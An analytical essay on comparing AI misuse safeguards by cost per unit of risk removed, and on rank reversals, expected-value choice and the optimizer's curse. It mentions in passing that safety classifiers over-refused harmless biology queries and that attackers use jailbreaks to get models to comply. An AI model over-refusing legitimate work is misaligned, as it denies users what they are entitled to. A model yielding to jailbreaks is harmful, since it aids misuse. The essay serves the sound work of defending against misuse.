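# Rank reversals in comparing AI safeguards by cost-effectiveness under deep uncertainty

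## How safeguards are ranked by cost per unit of risk removed, and how a ranking flips

A safeguard against AI misuse is a measure that makes it harder to use an AI model for serious harm, such as developing a biological weapon or breaking into the control systems of a power company. Developers can filter what a model produces, check who its users are, watch what they do with it, or keep dangerous material out of its training. These measures all cost money and many get in the way of honest users, so developers, and the regulators who set their duties, have to choose among them. One way to choose is cost-effectiveness analysis. Health economists divide the cost of a treatment by the healthy years of life it adds and compare treatments on that figure. Safeguards can be compared by their cost per unit of *risk removed*, where risk removed is the fall in expected yearly harm that a safeguard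 causes.

Catastrophic misuse of AI has left almost no record from which to estimate how much a safeguard reduces risk. An analyst can reverse the whole ranking by changing one assumption about attackers, even when the new value is well within the range that experts find plausible. A *rank reversal* is a change in which of two safeguards comes out ahead when an uncertain input or the method of comparison changes. Reversals are hardest to deal with under *deep uncertainty*, when the parties do not know, or do not agree on, the right model or the probabilities of its inputs.

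### Kinds of safeguard and what they cost

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the AI policy institute GovAI, sorts current practice into five safeguards on three levels. Developers change the model itself by filtering its training data and then training it further. They control its deployment by monitoring use and restricting access. They also evaluate the model before release, which informs the terms of release and the design of the other safeguards but doesn't directly stop attackers.

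Training-data filtering comes earliest. Before training begins, the developer removes documents on, say, enhancing pathogens from the text the model will learn from. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), a paper on how safety techniques could serve censorship, compares the resources that each kind of control requires. Changing the training data takes very high computing resources and high expertise. Later training takes moderate to high amounts of both, and controls on a running model take negligible to moderate computing and low to moderate expertise. Much of the cost of changing the data comes from training the model again from scratch. A developer who is about to train a new model anyway has only the added cost of filtering, plus the loss of any useful knowledge removed along with the dangerous kind.

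It is less clear how well the filtering works. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work on training data as a promising way to build strong safeguards into a model, but notes that web-scale datasets are hard to curate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists filtering errors, damage to data quality and the internet's many languages among the obstacles. It also raises a doubt that affects any ranking. If developers cannot predict which abilities a model will lack once particular documents are removed, they may be unable to choose mitigations in advance by expected effectiveness.

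In refusal training, the developer takes a model that has already acquired its knowledge and trains it on examples until it declines dangerous requests. The developer pays nearly all of the cost before release, since a refusal takes no more computing than an answer. But the knowledge stays in the model, and attackers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get the model to comply.

Filters exist largely because jailbreaks work. A filter is usually a classifier, a separate AI system that blocks exchanges it judges dangerous. Filters require extra computing and refuse some harmless queries, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published figures on both for one such system. Its first Constitutional Classifiers, trained on artificial examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content, increased computing by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by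 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the source of the newest figures, from January 2026, puts the extra computing at about 1% and refusals of harmless queries at 0.05%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains where the saving came from. The researchers began with a stronger classifier that judges each answer together with its question, which cost about 50% more to run than the old system. They then added a cheap classifier that screens all traffic first and passes on about a tenth for a second check. Because a flag at the first stage doesn't trigger a refusal, that classifier can be wrong fairly often without much harm. This arrangement, together with a more efficient model at the second stage, cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. Finally, they added a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main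 model already computes as it writes, which brought the total saving to more than a factor of 40. The 0.05% is the share of real traffic that the finished system flagged. Some of those flags were presumably correct, so the rate of false refusals may be a little lower.

If running a model costs $1 billion a year (an invented figure), a safeguard that adds 23.7% to the bill costs $237M a year, and one that adds 1% costs $10M. Better engineering alone can therefore move a safeguard from the bottom of a cost ranking to the top, even if nobody's view of attackers changes.

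How many honest users a filter turns away depends just as much on how broad the developer makes it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set broad classifiers over cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and sent flagged requests to a weaker model. This happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can hold many queries, so the figure is not directly comparable with 0.05%, but the launch version blocked almost every biology query. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut these diversions by about 85% but kept virology, toxicology and molecular design off limits. Anthropic defended the broad classifiers on the grounds that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and that waiting for a finer classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. The company was weighing cost against risk removed,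 but there was no published figure for the risk.

Safeguards also burden users in less obvious ways. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifier blocks before any answer appears. As of September 2026, biology was among the categories with the fewest false alarms. Monitoring over longer periods reduces privacy and takes staff time. For its most capable models, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days to find attacks that work across many requests.

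Access control screens users. OpenAI requires applicants for trusted access in biology to show a verifiable identity, an affiliation with an organisation, and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. Someone has to review those applications, and a competent researcher without an institution will struggle to qualify. Access control can also offset some of the burden that filters place on legitimate research. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that standard safeguards can create high friction for some researchers with beneficial aims, and is meant to give vetted institutions a less restricted service.

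Most of the cost of pre-deployment evaluation is skilled labour. In testing, people spent over 1,700 hours trying to break the new Constitutional Classifiers. The benefit of evaluation is hard to measure on the same scale as a filter's, because a test removes risk only if somebody acts on the result.

Data on the costs of safeguards are patchy, but developers can measure them. The effects are harder to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence on how effective safeguards are across real-world uses, and wide variation in how much developers disclose. Expert surveys do not fill this gap by themselves. In the survey behind *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 70% and 86% of experts, depending on the risk, agreed that risk assessment before deployment would be effective. For sharing reports of incidents and security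 threats, the range was 70% to 91%. Almost all the experts thought both measures were feasible. These percentages are too close together to support much of a ranking, and they don't measure cost. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reported in 2025 that some developers and outside researchers had begun to use safeguard tests to estimate the remaining risk. Those estimates are much closer to what a ranking requires.

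### Risk as a product of four factors

An estimate of remaining risk needs a model of where the risk comes from. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build theirs from four factors, which multiply:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They estimate the factors first for attackers who make little or no use of AI, and then for attackers with a model of a given ability. The gap between the two estimates reflects the model's *uplift*, which is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in expected harm, from access to an AI model. A safeguard on the model can remove at most this added risk, so the risk from attackers who never needed the model remains.

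Murray and colleagues get their numbers from experts. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. The experts then discuss their answers and may revise them. A computer draws many random combinations of values from the resulting ranges to produce a spread of possible yearly harm. Murray and colleagues have tried the method mainly on cyberattacks, where damage is measured in dollars and past incidents provide base rates. They note that data on actual harm are scarce for most misuse of AI.

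The equation is useful for ranking because safeguards affect different parts of it. An identity check mainly reduces the number of attackers who get in. Monitoring that leads to bans reduces the number of attempts. Data filtering, refusal training and output filters reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds.

None of these reductions carries over fully to total risk, for two reasons. In *bypass*, an attacker still gets the blocked help from the same model, through a jailbreak or a borrowed account. In *substitution*, a blocked attacker does the same harm with another model or method. A filter that blocks nine in ten dangerous requests removes much less than 90% of the risk if the people behind those requests rephrase them or go elsewhere.

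A safeguard that defeats one kind of attacker may barely slow another, so it helps to calculate the product separately for novices and skilled attackers and then add the two. The *skilled share*, written q, is the fraction of expected harm that comes from skilled attackers, not the fraction of attackers who are skilled. Suppose there are 100 novices for every skilled attacker, and all of them make equally many attempts and do equal harm when they succeed. If a skilled attacker's attempt is 25 times as likely to succeed as a novice's, q is 0.2. If it is 900 times as likely, q is 0.9. These figures are invented, but two careful people could easily disagree that much about the ratio between two very small probabilities that no one has observed.

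### A worked example

All numbers in this example are illustrative. A developer is considering two safeguards against one pathway to catastrophic misuse. The pathway's expected yearly harm equals 100 risk units. Each safeguard's cost includes computing, staff and the burden on legitimate users.

An output filter costs $10M a year. It stops 80% of the harm from novices but only 20% of the harm from skilled attackers, who are better at getting round it. An identity check costs $15M a year and stops 60% of the harm from both groups. These percentages already allow for some bypass and substitution, so different assumptions about either would change them. Using the same 60% for both groups is a simplification. It means that the split of harm between novices and skilled attackers affects the share of total harm the filter stops, but not the share the identity check stops.

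When the skilled share is q, the filter removes 80 × (1 − q) units of risk from novices and 20 × q from skilled attackers, for a total of 80 − 60q. The identity check removes 60 units for any value of q.

| Skilled share (q) | Filter: units removed | Filter: cost per unit | Identity check: units removed | Identity check: cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 68 | $0.15M | 60 | $0.25M |
| 0.5 | 50 | $0.20M | 60 | $0.25M |
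| 2/3 | 40 | $0.25M | 60 | $0.25M |
| 0.9 | 26 | $0.38M | 60 | $0.25M |

If novices do most of the harm, the filter removes more risk than the identity check and costs less. At a skilled share (q) of 0.9, the filter still costs less in total, but it removes only 26 units of risk at about $0.38M each, compared with $0.25M each for the identity check. The two tie when $10M divided by 80 − 60q equals $0.25M, which happens when the filter removes 40 units and q is 2/3. As q rises past this break-even share, the option with the lower cost per unit changes from the filter to the identity check.

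The top and bottom rows differ only in the assumption about who the attackers are, and people disagree about that. Anthropic gave concern about well-resourced attackers as one reason for the breadth of Fable 5's biology filter, while someone who worries mainly about chatbots helping large numbers of untrained people would put q much lower. Better measurements of computing costs or false refusals would not settle which safeguard ranks higher unless they changed the costs a good deal.

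The row for 0.5 shows a second kind of flip. The filter costs less per unit of risk removed, but the identity check removes ten more units, so two developers who agree on every input will choose differently if one ranks by cost per unit and the other by total risk removed. The extra ten units cost an extra $5M, or $0.5M each. Whether they are worth that depends on the *value per unit*, v, which is the amount in millions of dollars that the decision-maker would pay to remove one unit of risk. The decision-maker can use v to compare safeguards by *net benefit*, the value of the risk removed minus the cost of the safeguard. The safeguard with the lowest cost per unit does not always have the highest net benefit.

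### An older meaning of rank reversal

The term "rank reversal" has a longer history in multi-criteria decision-making, the study of how to choose among options that score well on some measures and badly on others. There it usually refers to a stranger effect, in which adding an option changes how the existing ones rank against each other. In 1983 Belton and Gear showed that this could happen in the analytic hierarchy process, a popular scoring method, when the added option was a copy of an existing one.

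In an invented example, option X scores 9 on the first criterion and 1 on the second, while option Y scores 1 and 4. The method converts the scores on each criterion into shares that add up to one, then averages each option's shares, here with equal weights. X gets 0.55 and Y gets 0.45. Adding an exact copy of X cuts X's share on the first criterion from 0.90 to 0.47, but cuts Y's share on the second only from 0.80 to 0.67. X's average falls to 0.32 and Y's to 0.36, so Y now ranks above X, although there is no new information about either option.

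Many analysts treat a reversal of that sort as a symptom of a faulty method, though the field still argues about when it is one. Ranking by cost per unit of risk removed can't produce such a reversal, at least when the safeguards are alternatives, because adding a third safeguard to the list changes neither the filter's cost nor the amount of risk it removes, 80 − 60q. The flip at a skilled share of 2/3 can occur with a sound method. If q is 0.9, the identity check is the cheaper way to remove a unit of risk, and a method that failed to switch would be faulty. Analysts in that field also speak of rank reversal when two methods order the same options differently, as cost per unit and total risk removed do at a skilled share of 0.5.

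### Ranking anyway

The most familiar approach for a developer with money for one safeguard and no agreed figure for q is to put probabilities on the possible values of q and choose the safeguard with the higher expected net benefit. However, whichever safeguard looks cheapest probably owes some of its lead to lucky errors in the estimates. Some analysts would rather report how likely each safeguard is to be the best. Stricter analysts would rank two safeguards only where one dominates, doing at least as well on every plausible assumption and better on some, and would leave other pairs unranked. Those who distrust any single set of probabilities use many and look for a robust choice, one whose regret (the shortfall from the best choice in hindsight) stays tolerable across all of them. The developer could also pay for evidence before paying for a safeguard. The worth of that evidence is its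 *value of information*, which is how much the expected result of a decision improves if something uncertain is learned before deciding.

Much of the disagreement between these views would shrink with better evidence on how many attackers there are, how skilled they are, how often they get past a safeguard, where they go when they fail, and how much of the expected harm comes from a few of the worst events. It also matters which of these uncertainties affect both safeguards equally, and so cancel out in the comparison, and whether multiplying four factors together reasonably describes how misuse leads to harm.

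## Ranking safeguards by expected value

A developer who does not know the skilled share must still decide which safeguard, if any, to release the model with, and attackers will target the model whatever the developer chooses. People who rank by expected value therefore conclude that doubt about a ranking is no reason to withhold it. They choose the option with the highest expected net benefit, even when its lead is small and the ranking could easily be wrong. Health economists have defended this position at length because health services face a similar problem when the evidence for a new drug is promising but thin.

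### Why not wait for proof

Medical researchers usually ask whether the difference between two treatments is statistically significant. By convention, it is significant if a difference at least that large would arise by chance less than one time in twenty when the treatments are equally good. In *The irrelevance of inference*, Claxton (1999) argued that such rules are arbitrary and irrelevant to choosing a treatment. Claxton argued that a health service should adopt the treatment with the higher mean net benefit, whether or not the difference is significant, and that the spread of possible results matters only for deciding whether to gather more evidence, a separate decision to make at the same time.

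The argument rests on the fact that nobody can put off the choice. A scientist can decline to reject a hypothesis and wait for more data, but a doctor treating a patient must decide whether to prescribe the drug. Claxton, Neumann and colleagues (2001), in *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis*, add that a dollar of net benefit lost by wrongly keeping the old treatment matters as much as one lost by wrongly adopting the new one. A significance test favours whichever treatment is already in use, and they regard that as an accident of history.

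Claxton and colleagues use the example of donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The clinical trial had lasted only 24 weeks, so to estimate costs and benefits over about four years, they simulated how patients move between mild, moderate and severe disease, and used the judgements of 13 clinical experts about how long the drug keeps working. With a year of healthy life valued at $50,000, the drug had an average net benefit of $1,220 per patient, with a standard deviation of $2,168. It had a 68% probability of being cost-effective, well short of what the usual rules require. A health service that followed those rules would refuse the drug, even though refusing was more likely to be the worse option. They estimated that refusing it would cost $1,064M across current and future American patients.

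Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, make the same point with a traveller choosing between two buses to catch a train. In the past, one bus has reached the station in time on 70% of trips and the other on 67%, a difference that is far from statistically significant. If the buses are otherwise alike, the traveller should still take the first, since the alternative is to toss a coin.

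Vickers and colleagues calculated what requiring statistical significance would mean for a tool that predicts which men need a prostate biopsy. In their invented but realistic case, a study of 600 patients suggests that the tool would spare 9 men in 100 a biopsy. Showing a significant benefit for men who would want a biopsy at a 7.5% risk of cancer would take about 12,000 patients. For men who would want one at a 5% risk, even 250,000 would probably not be enough. There are nowhere near that many cases of catastrophic AI misuse to study. A developer who waited for significant evidence that one safeguard prevents more catastrophes than another would probably never get it, and would meanwhile keep whatever safeguards it already had. Vickers and colleagues note that people have used calls for further research to delay restrictions on tobacco and pollution.

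Unlike the doctor, developers can hold the model back. Delay has its own drawbacks and benefits, so it belongs on the list with the other options. Anthropic treated it that way when it released Fable 5 with a broad biology filter instead of waiting for a finer one.

### Averaging the wrong thing

Suppose, for illustration, that the developer in the worked example thinks the skilled share, q, is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.9. The filter removes 68 units of risk if q is 0.2 and 26 if q is 0.9, an average of 47. The identity check removes 60 in both cases. An analyst can calculate the average cost per unit of risk removed in two ways, which rank the safeguards differently.

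| | Filter | Identity check |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per unit if q is 0.2 | $0.147M | $0.25M |
| Cost per unit if q is 0.9 | $0.385M | $0.25M |
| Average of the two ratios | $0.266M | $0.25M |
| Cost divided by average units removed | $0.213M | $0.25M |

The bottom row is the right one for a *risk-neutral* chooser, who values a gamble at its average and so is indifferent between removing 47 units for certain and having an even chance of removing 68 or 26. Suppose ten developers are in this position, with q at 0.2 for five and 0.9 for the other five. If all ten buy the filter, they spend $100M and remove 470 units, at $0.213M per unit. If they all buy the identity check instead, they spend $150M and remove 600 units, at $0.25M per unit.

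The developer pays $10M for the output filter however much risk it removes. The average of the ratios is too high because it gives both ratios equal weight, although the filter removes 68 units at the low price and only 26 at the high one. That average would be the right figure for a developer who had promised to remove exactly one unit of risk and could buy filtering by the unit, at a price of $0.147M or $0.385M depending on q.

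The average of ratios also depends on whether the analyst divides cost by effect or effect by cost. With effect divided by cost, the filter removes either 6.8 or 2.6 units per million dollars, an average of 4.7, against 4 for the identity check, so the filter is ahead again. *Estimating CE Ratios under Second-order Uncertainty* (Stinnett and Paltiel, 1997) showed that dividing average cost by average effect follows from the theory behind cost-effectiveness analysis, whereas averaging the ratios is internally inconsistent and can lead to inefficient choices.

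People still average cost-effectiveness ratios instead of dividing expected cost by expected effect, partly because simulation software makes this easy. *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a $10,000 programme that is equally likely to save 1, 100 or 199 lives. The programme costs $100 per expected life saved, but a popular estimation tool gave a mean cost per life of $3,400. The post lists three real estimates with the same problem, and correcting one of them changed its result by an order of magnitude. An analyst using the method of Murray and colleagues would make the same mistake by dividing cost by risk removed within each random draw and then averaging the results.

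One commenter on the post objected that luck evens out over many programmes, whereas ignorance of a fixed fact doesn't. The skilled share looks more like a fixed fact. It may be much the same for every developer, in which case my ten imaginary developers would all remove 68 units or all remove 26. That makes the total more of a gamble, but the expected removal is still 47 units per developer, and a risk-neutral chooser considers only that. Someone who dislikes the gamble has a reason to depart from expected value, but averaging ratios is a poor way to express caution when inverting the ratio reverses the answer.

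Andrews (2025), in *Economic Evaluation Under Ambiguity and Structural Uncertainties*, proved that when a decision-maker compares one option with the status quo, uncertainty about benefits can make the two calculations disagree, but uncertainty about costs or the value of a unit does not do so by itself. If the doubts about benefits are unrelated to the other two, a decision-maker who averages ratios will sometimes reject an option that has a positive expected net benefit, but will never accept one that lacks it. In the worked example, a developer who would pay $0.25M per unit should prefer the filter to no safeguard, because it brings an expected $11.75M of risk reduction for $10M. The same developer would reject it based on the average of ratios, which is $0.266M per unit. Averaging ratios therefore penalises safeguards whose effects are uncertain, which probably include most new ones.

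### Net benefit and the incremental ratio

The correct ratio doesn't show how much risk each safeguard removes. Net benefit accounts for this because it is the value of the risk removed minus the cost. If q is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.9, the expected net benefit in millions of dollars is 47v − 10 for the filter and 60v − 15 for the identity check, where v is the value of removing one unit of risk.

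| Value per unit (v) | Filter: expected net benefit | Identity check: expected net benefit | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2M | −$0.6M | −$3.0M | Neither |
| $0.3M | $4.1M | $3.0M | Filter |
| $0.5M | $13.5M | $15.0M | Identity check |

Health economists find the switching point with the *incremental cost-effectiveness ratio*, the extra cost of moving from one option to another divided by the extra effect. Moving from the filter to the identity check costs $5M more and removes 13 more units on average, so the incremental ratio is $0.385M. The identity check is the better choice for anyone who values a unit above that, even though its own cost per unit is higher than the filter's. (The filter's cost per unit at a skilled share of 0.9 is also $0.385M, but that is a coincidence.)

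Analysts have to be careful with incremental ratios when they don't know which option removes more risk. If q is 0.2, the identity check costs $5M more and removes 8 fewer units, for a ratio of −$0.625M per unit. If q is 0.9, it removes 34 more units at $0.147M each. The average of those two ratios, about −$0.24M, isn't useful because a negative ratio can mean either that an option costs more and removes less risk or that it costs less and removes more. Net benefit avoids this problem because it involves no division and a higher figure is always better. *Net Health Benefits* set out the approach as a replacement for confidence intervals around cost-effectiveness ratios, which the paper found inappropriate in many situations.

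Net benefit can also show what Claxton's argument would mean for the developer. At a value of $0.5M per unit, the identity check beats the filter by $12M if q is 0.9 and loses to it by $9M if q is 0.2. On average it is ahead by $1.5M, a lead that would not be significant on any conventional test. A developer who already had the filter and kept it for that reason would give up an expected $1.5M a year. Under the same rule, a developer who had started with the identity check would keep it, so two developers with the same evidence and values would end up with different safeguards only because of what they had installed first.

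### What the chooser has to supply

Ranking by expected value requires a probability for every uncertain input. I made up the even chance in the example, and a real developer would have little more to go on. The example needs less than a full set of probabilities, because the filter's effect falls linearly as q rises, so only the average value of q matters. Any probabilities that give q an average of 0.55 produce the same 47 units. But a full risk estimate multiplies several uncertain factors, and if those tend to rise and fall together, the analyst also needs probabilities for their combinations. Andrews accepts that it is sometimes unreasonable to expect a decision-maker to supply all these probabilities.

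Claxton and colleagues reply that other methods need the same judgements but hide them. No experiment had measured how well donepezil worked after 24 weeks. An analyst who avoids guessing by counting only the benefits within the trial is in effect assuming that the drug stops working the day the trial ends, which also has no experimental support and which many clinicians would not believe. Claxton and colleagues prefer to state their speculation openly so that others can dispute it.

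The same reply applies to safeguards. At $0.5M per unit, the identity check has a higher expected net benefit than the filter if the probability that q is 0.9 rather than 0.2 is more than about 43%. A developer who installs the filter is acting as if the probability were lower, even if no one at the company has considered it.

I find this persuasive, but only up to a point. It shows that a choice has implications for what one ought to believe, which is a weaker claim than saying that inventing a probability improves choices. A written figure of 50% is easier to challenge than a hunch, but also easier to mistake for a measurement. Some people would also refuse to name a single probability because they think the evidence supports only a wide range.

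Claxton and colleagues treat the value per unit as a value judgement for the decision-maker, and ran their analysis for values from $1,000 to $100,000 per healthy year. Health services can follow convention. NICE, which appraises treatments for the health service in England, has a standard range, which the British government agreed in 2025 to raise to between £25,000 and £35,000. The value is harder to set for safeguards, because a risk unit in the example is one hundredth of the pathway's expected harm, so its value depends on how bad the pathway is. Someone who puts that harm at $20M a year should buy neither safeguard, and someone who puts it at $50M should buy the identity check. A developer who ranks safeguards by cost per unit still sets a value implicitly when deciding where to stop buying protection.

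Risk neutrality may be the hardest of these demands to accept for catastrophes. At $0.3M per unit, the filter has the higher expected net benefit, $4.1M against $3M. But it will yield either a gain of $10.4M or a loss of $2.2M, while the identity check yields $3M in both cases. A cautious board might give up $1.1M on average for that certainty. Claxton and colleagues allow that a decision-maker may care about risk, fairness or rare disasters. They would include the concern in the measure of outcome, for instance by giving more weight to harm from the worst events, and then choose the option with the best average as before.

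They make a further exception for decisions with large sunk costs or irreversible effects. This could matter a good deal for AI safeguards, because a developer can switch off an output filter within a day but cannot recall a model once the public has downloaded it. When a step is irreversible, keeping the option to wait has a value that a simple comparison of averages leaves out.

The rule also takes the averages themselves at face value, including any lucky errors that put an option at the top.

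## Why the safeguard that looks cheapest is probably overrated

An analyst who estimates the effects of ten safeguards will overrate some and underrate others. The one ranked first is more likely to be overrated, because an error in its favor helps a safeguard reach the top. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. A decision-maker who always picks the option with the highest estimate should therefore expect the result to fall short of its estimate.

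In their simplest case, three options are all truly worth zero, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision-maker expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. This gap grows with the number of options. It reaches 1.54 for ten options, according to the paper's figures as reprinted in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019), and about 2 for thirty, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

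*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that the option a decision-maker picks is overestimated on average, unless they are certain to pick the truly best one. The picked option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero.

Three options with the same true value are the worst case, because only estimation error determines which one looks best. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with true values a fixed gap apart, but a mistake in the simulation made the disappointment look too small. The table gives some of the corrected figures from Smith and Winkler (2007).

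| Gap between neighbouring options (in standard deviations of the error) | Average overestimate of the pick | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a gap of one, someone who picks the right option almost three times in four will still get, on average, about half a standard deviation less than the estimate. The exact figure is 0.54, not the 0.22 given in the original paper.

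The optimizer's curse is milder when estimates share the same errors and worse when their errors run in opposite directions. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options, each of which the analyst is equally likely to rate too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision-maker picks that option. If the errors always match, the chosen option is overrated half the time and underrated half the time, so the errors average out. If they are always opposite, one option is always overrated, and the decision-maker always picks it. Estimates for safeguards share some inputs, such as the number of attackers, which should make the curse milder. But an analyst who sets the share of attackers who are skilled, q, too low will overrate an output filter and underrate any safeguard that works mainly against skilled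 attackers, which makes the curse worse.

### Pulling estimates towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a *prior*, a judgement about how good such options usually are and how much they vary. If both the prior and the errors follow a bell curve, the calculation is simple:

adjusted estimate = prior mean + weight × (estimate − prior mean)

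weight = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the weight on an estimate falls quickly as it gets noisier. Statisticians call the resulting pull towards the prior *shrinkage*.

Suppose safeguards remove 4 units of risk per million dollars on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the identity check in the worked example matches this average. The developer is considering two other safeguards. One is new and looks excellent, but its estimate is rough. The other looks merely good, but testers have measured it well.

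| | New safeguard | Tested safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated units removed per $1M | 8 | 6 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 2 | 0.5 |
| Weight on the estimate | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Adjusted units removed per $1M | 4.8 | 5.6 |

The new safeguard loses four-fifths of its apparent advantage over the prior and the tested one loses a fifth, so the tested one now ranks higher. This reversal does not depend on risk aversion. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*, a blog post about a charity evaluator, argues that even a risk-neutral chooser should penalise uncertain estimates. A developer can still choose the safeguard with the highest expected net benefit, as long as the expectation takes the prior into account.

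*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that if the prior is right, the remedy reduces the average disappointment to zero, and choosing by the adjusted estimates gives results at least as good, on average, as choosing by the raw ones. Neither guarantee holds if the prior differs from the real spread of values. People who know little tend to choose a prior that is too wide, which leaves some of the overestimate uncorrected.

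Shrinkage does not always change the choice. If every estimate is equally noisy and has the same prior, shrinkage moves them all by the same proportion and their order stays the same. The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in a 2026 blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, that someone who picks the option that looks best may be choosing well but will be too optimistic about the result. Similarly, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) found in *Valuing Winners* that picking the highest uncorrected estimate led to the least regret in simulated experiments, but their main simulations gave every option equally noisy estimates. The safeguards on a developer's list range from filters that people have attacked for thousands of hours to proposals on paper, so some estimates are noisier than others and shrinkage can change their order.

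An inflated forecast can do harm even when correcting it doesn't change the ranking. Suppose the new safeguard costs $10M and is forecast to remove 80 of the pathway's 100 risk units, leaving 20. After the adjustment, it removes 48 and leaves 52. A developer who relied on the original forecast when deciding whether to release a more capable model would be accepting 2.6 times as much risk as it thought.

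### Where the cut should be largest

A cost-effectiveness estimate needs the largest cut when nobody has tested the safeguard. The estimate then rests on an argument about how attackers would respond, and a standard deviation of 2 may well be too small for its noise. Most of that noise comes from estimating how much risk the safeguard removes, since developers can measure the cost.

Safeguards that only their developer has tested deserve extra suspicion. The same people may design the safeguard, choose the test attacks and decide when to stop improving it, and at each step they can keep a result that happens to be favourable. They also have an interest in a good result, which can bias the estimate. The formula above corrects only for noise, so an analyst who suspects bias has to subtract an allowance for it before applying the formula.

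When many candidates are compared, the winner's score is suspect even if everyone involved is careful. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system that improves the instructions given to AI models by testing many variants. The paper reports a measured gain of 29.4% but calls that figure optimistically biased, because the system kept the variants that had scored best. The correction moves every variant's estimate strongly towards a shared prior, because the measurement noise was larger than the real spread between variants. A developer who tries thirty versions of a classifier on one set of attacks and publishes the best score has the same problem.

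Demanding stronger results doesn't remove the winner's curse. In *Bayesian methods to overcome the winner's curse in genetic studies*, Xu, Craiu and Sun (2011) explain that the effects geneticists first report are often grossly inflated compared with those in follow-up samples. An effect has to pass a strict significance threshold to count as a discovery, and errors that inflate it help it pass. Their correction uses a prior that allows for a significant result being due to chance. A similar prior might suit safeguards, since some of them may do almost nothing against a determined attacker.

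A second, independent test avoids the need for a prior. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that if the developer picks a filter using one set of results and forecasts its effect from another, the forecast is right on average. The developer could choose the filter, and a separate team could then attack it. The drawback is that the choice uses only some of the data. Berman and colleagues calculate that splitting the data in half multiplies the noise in the comparison by about 1.4, which leads to more wrong picks. The second team would also have to find its own attacks, because if both tests miss the same jailbreak, the second repeats the first's error.

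### Where the prior comes from

Ben-Haim objects that the Bayesian remedy requires someone to supply the probabilities. In the example, the ranking depends on them. The tested safeguard leads only if the prior's standard deviation is below about 1.9. At 3, the new safeguard's estimate falls only to 6.8, still above the tested one's 5.9. Raising the prior mean from 4 to above 5.3 also puts the new safeguard ahead. Using the remedy to make a ranking more reliable therefore adds two more assumptions, the prior's mean and standard deviation, that can reverse it.

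A former GiveWell analyst raised this objection in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). The analyst accepts that the remedy may be excellent for an organisation with long records of its predictions and their outcomes, but most charitable programmes have no such records. The analyst argues that inventing a prior instead replaces a hard problem with one that only looks easier, because being ignorant of something is different from having a probability distribution for it. The problem is harder still for safeguards, because a charity can at least count malaria deaths, whereas nobody has observed the yearly harm from catastrophic misuse with and without a filter.

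One reply is the point Claxton and colleagues made about hidden judgements. Taking estimates at face value gives the same ranking as using an extremely wide prior, on which 400 units per million dollars is about as believable as 4. Developers know more than that. In the worked example, the pathway has only 100 units, so a $10M safeguard cannot remove more than 10 units per million dollars. This is a good argument against using no prior, but it does little to settle whether the standard deviation should be 1 or 3, and the ranking depends on that.

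Another reply is to estimate the prior from the candidates, using their average as the prior mean and estimating how much of the spread between them is real. Berman and colleagues find this most useful when there are many options, because the estimate of the real spread is unreliable when there are few. The method could help a developer choose among dozens of versions of one filter, but it would help much less in choosing between filters, identity checks and monitoring, because there are only a handful of such options and less reason to think they resemble each other.

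GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, published in December 2023, describes a less formal approach, in which GiveWell adjusts the inputs rather than the final figure. It cuts the measured effect of childhood deworming on adult income by 87%, because nobody has replicated the result and it seems too large given the small effects on outcomes such as years of schooling. For a malaria drug programme backed by several good randomised trials, it takes the result more or less at face value. The staff say they have better intuitions about a plausible effect on income than about a plausible cost-effectiveness figure. The same is probably true of safeguards. A security expert can judge whether a filter would really stop 80% of novices, but is unlikely to have an intuition about units of risk reduced per million dollars.

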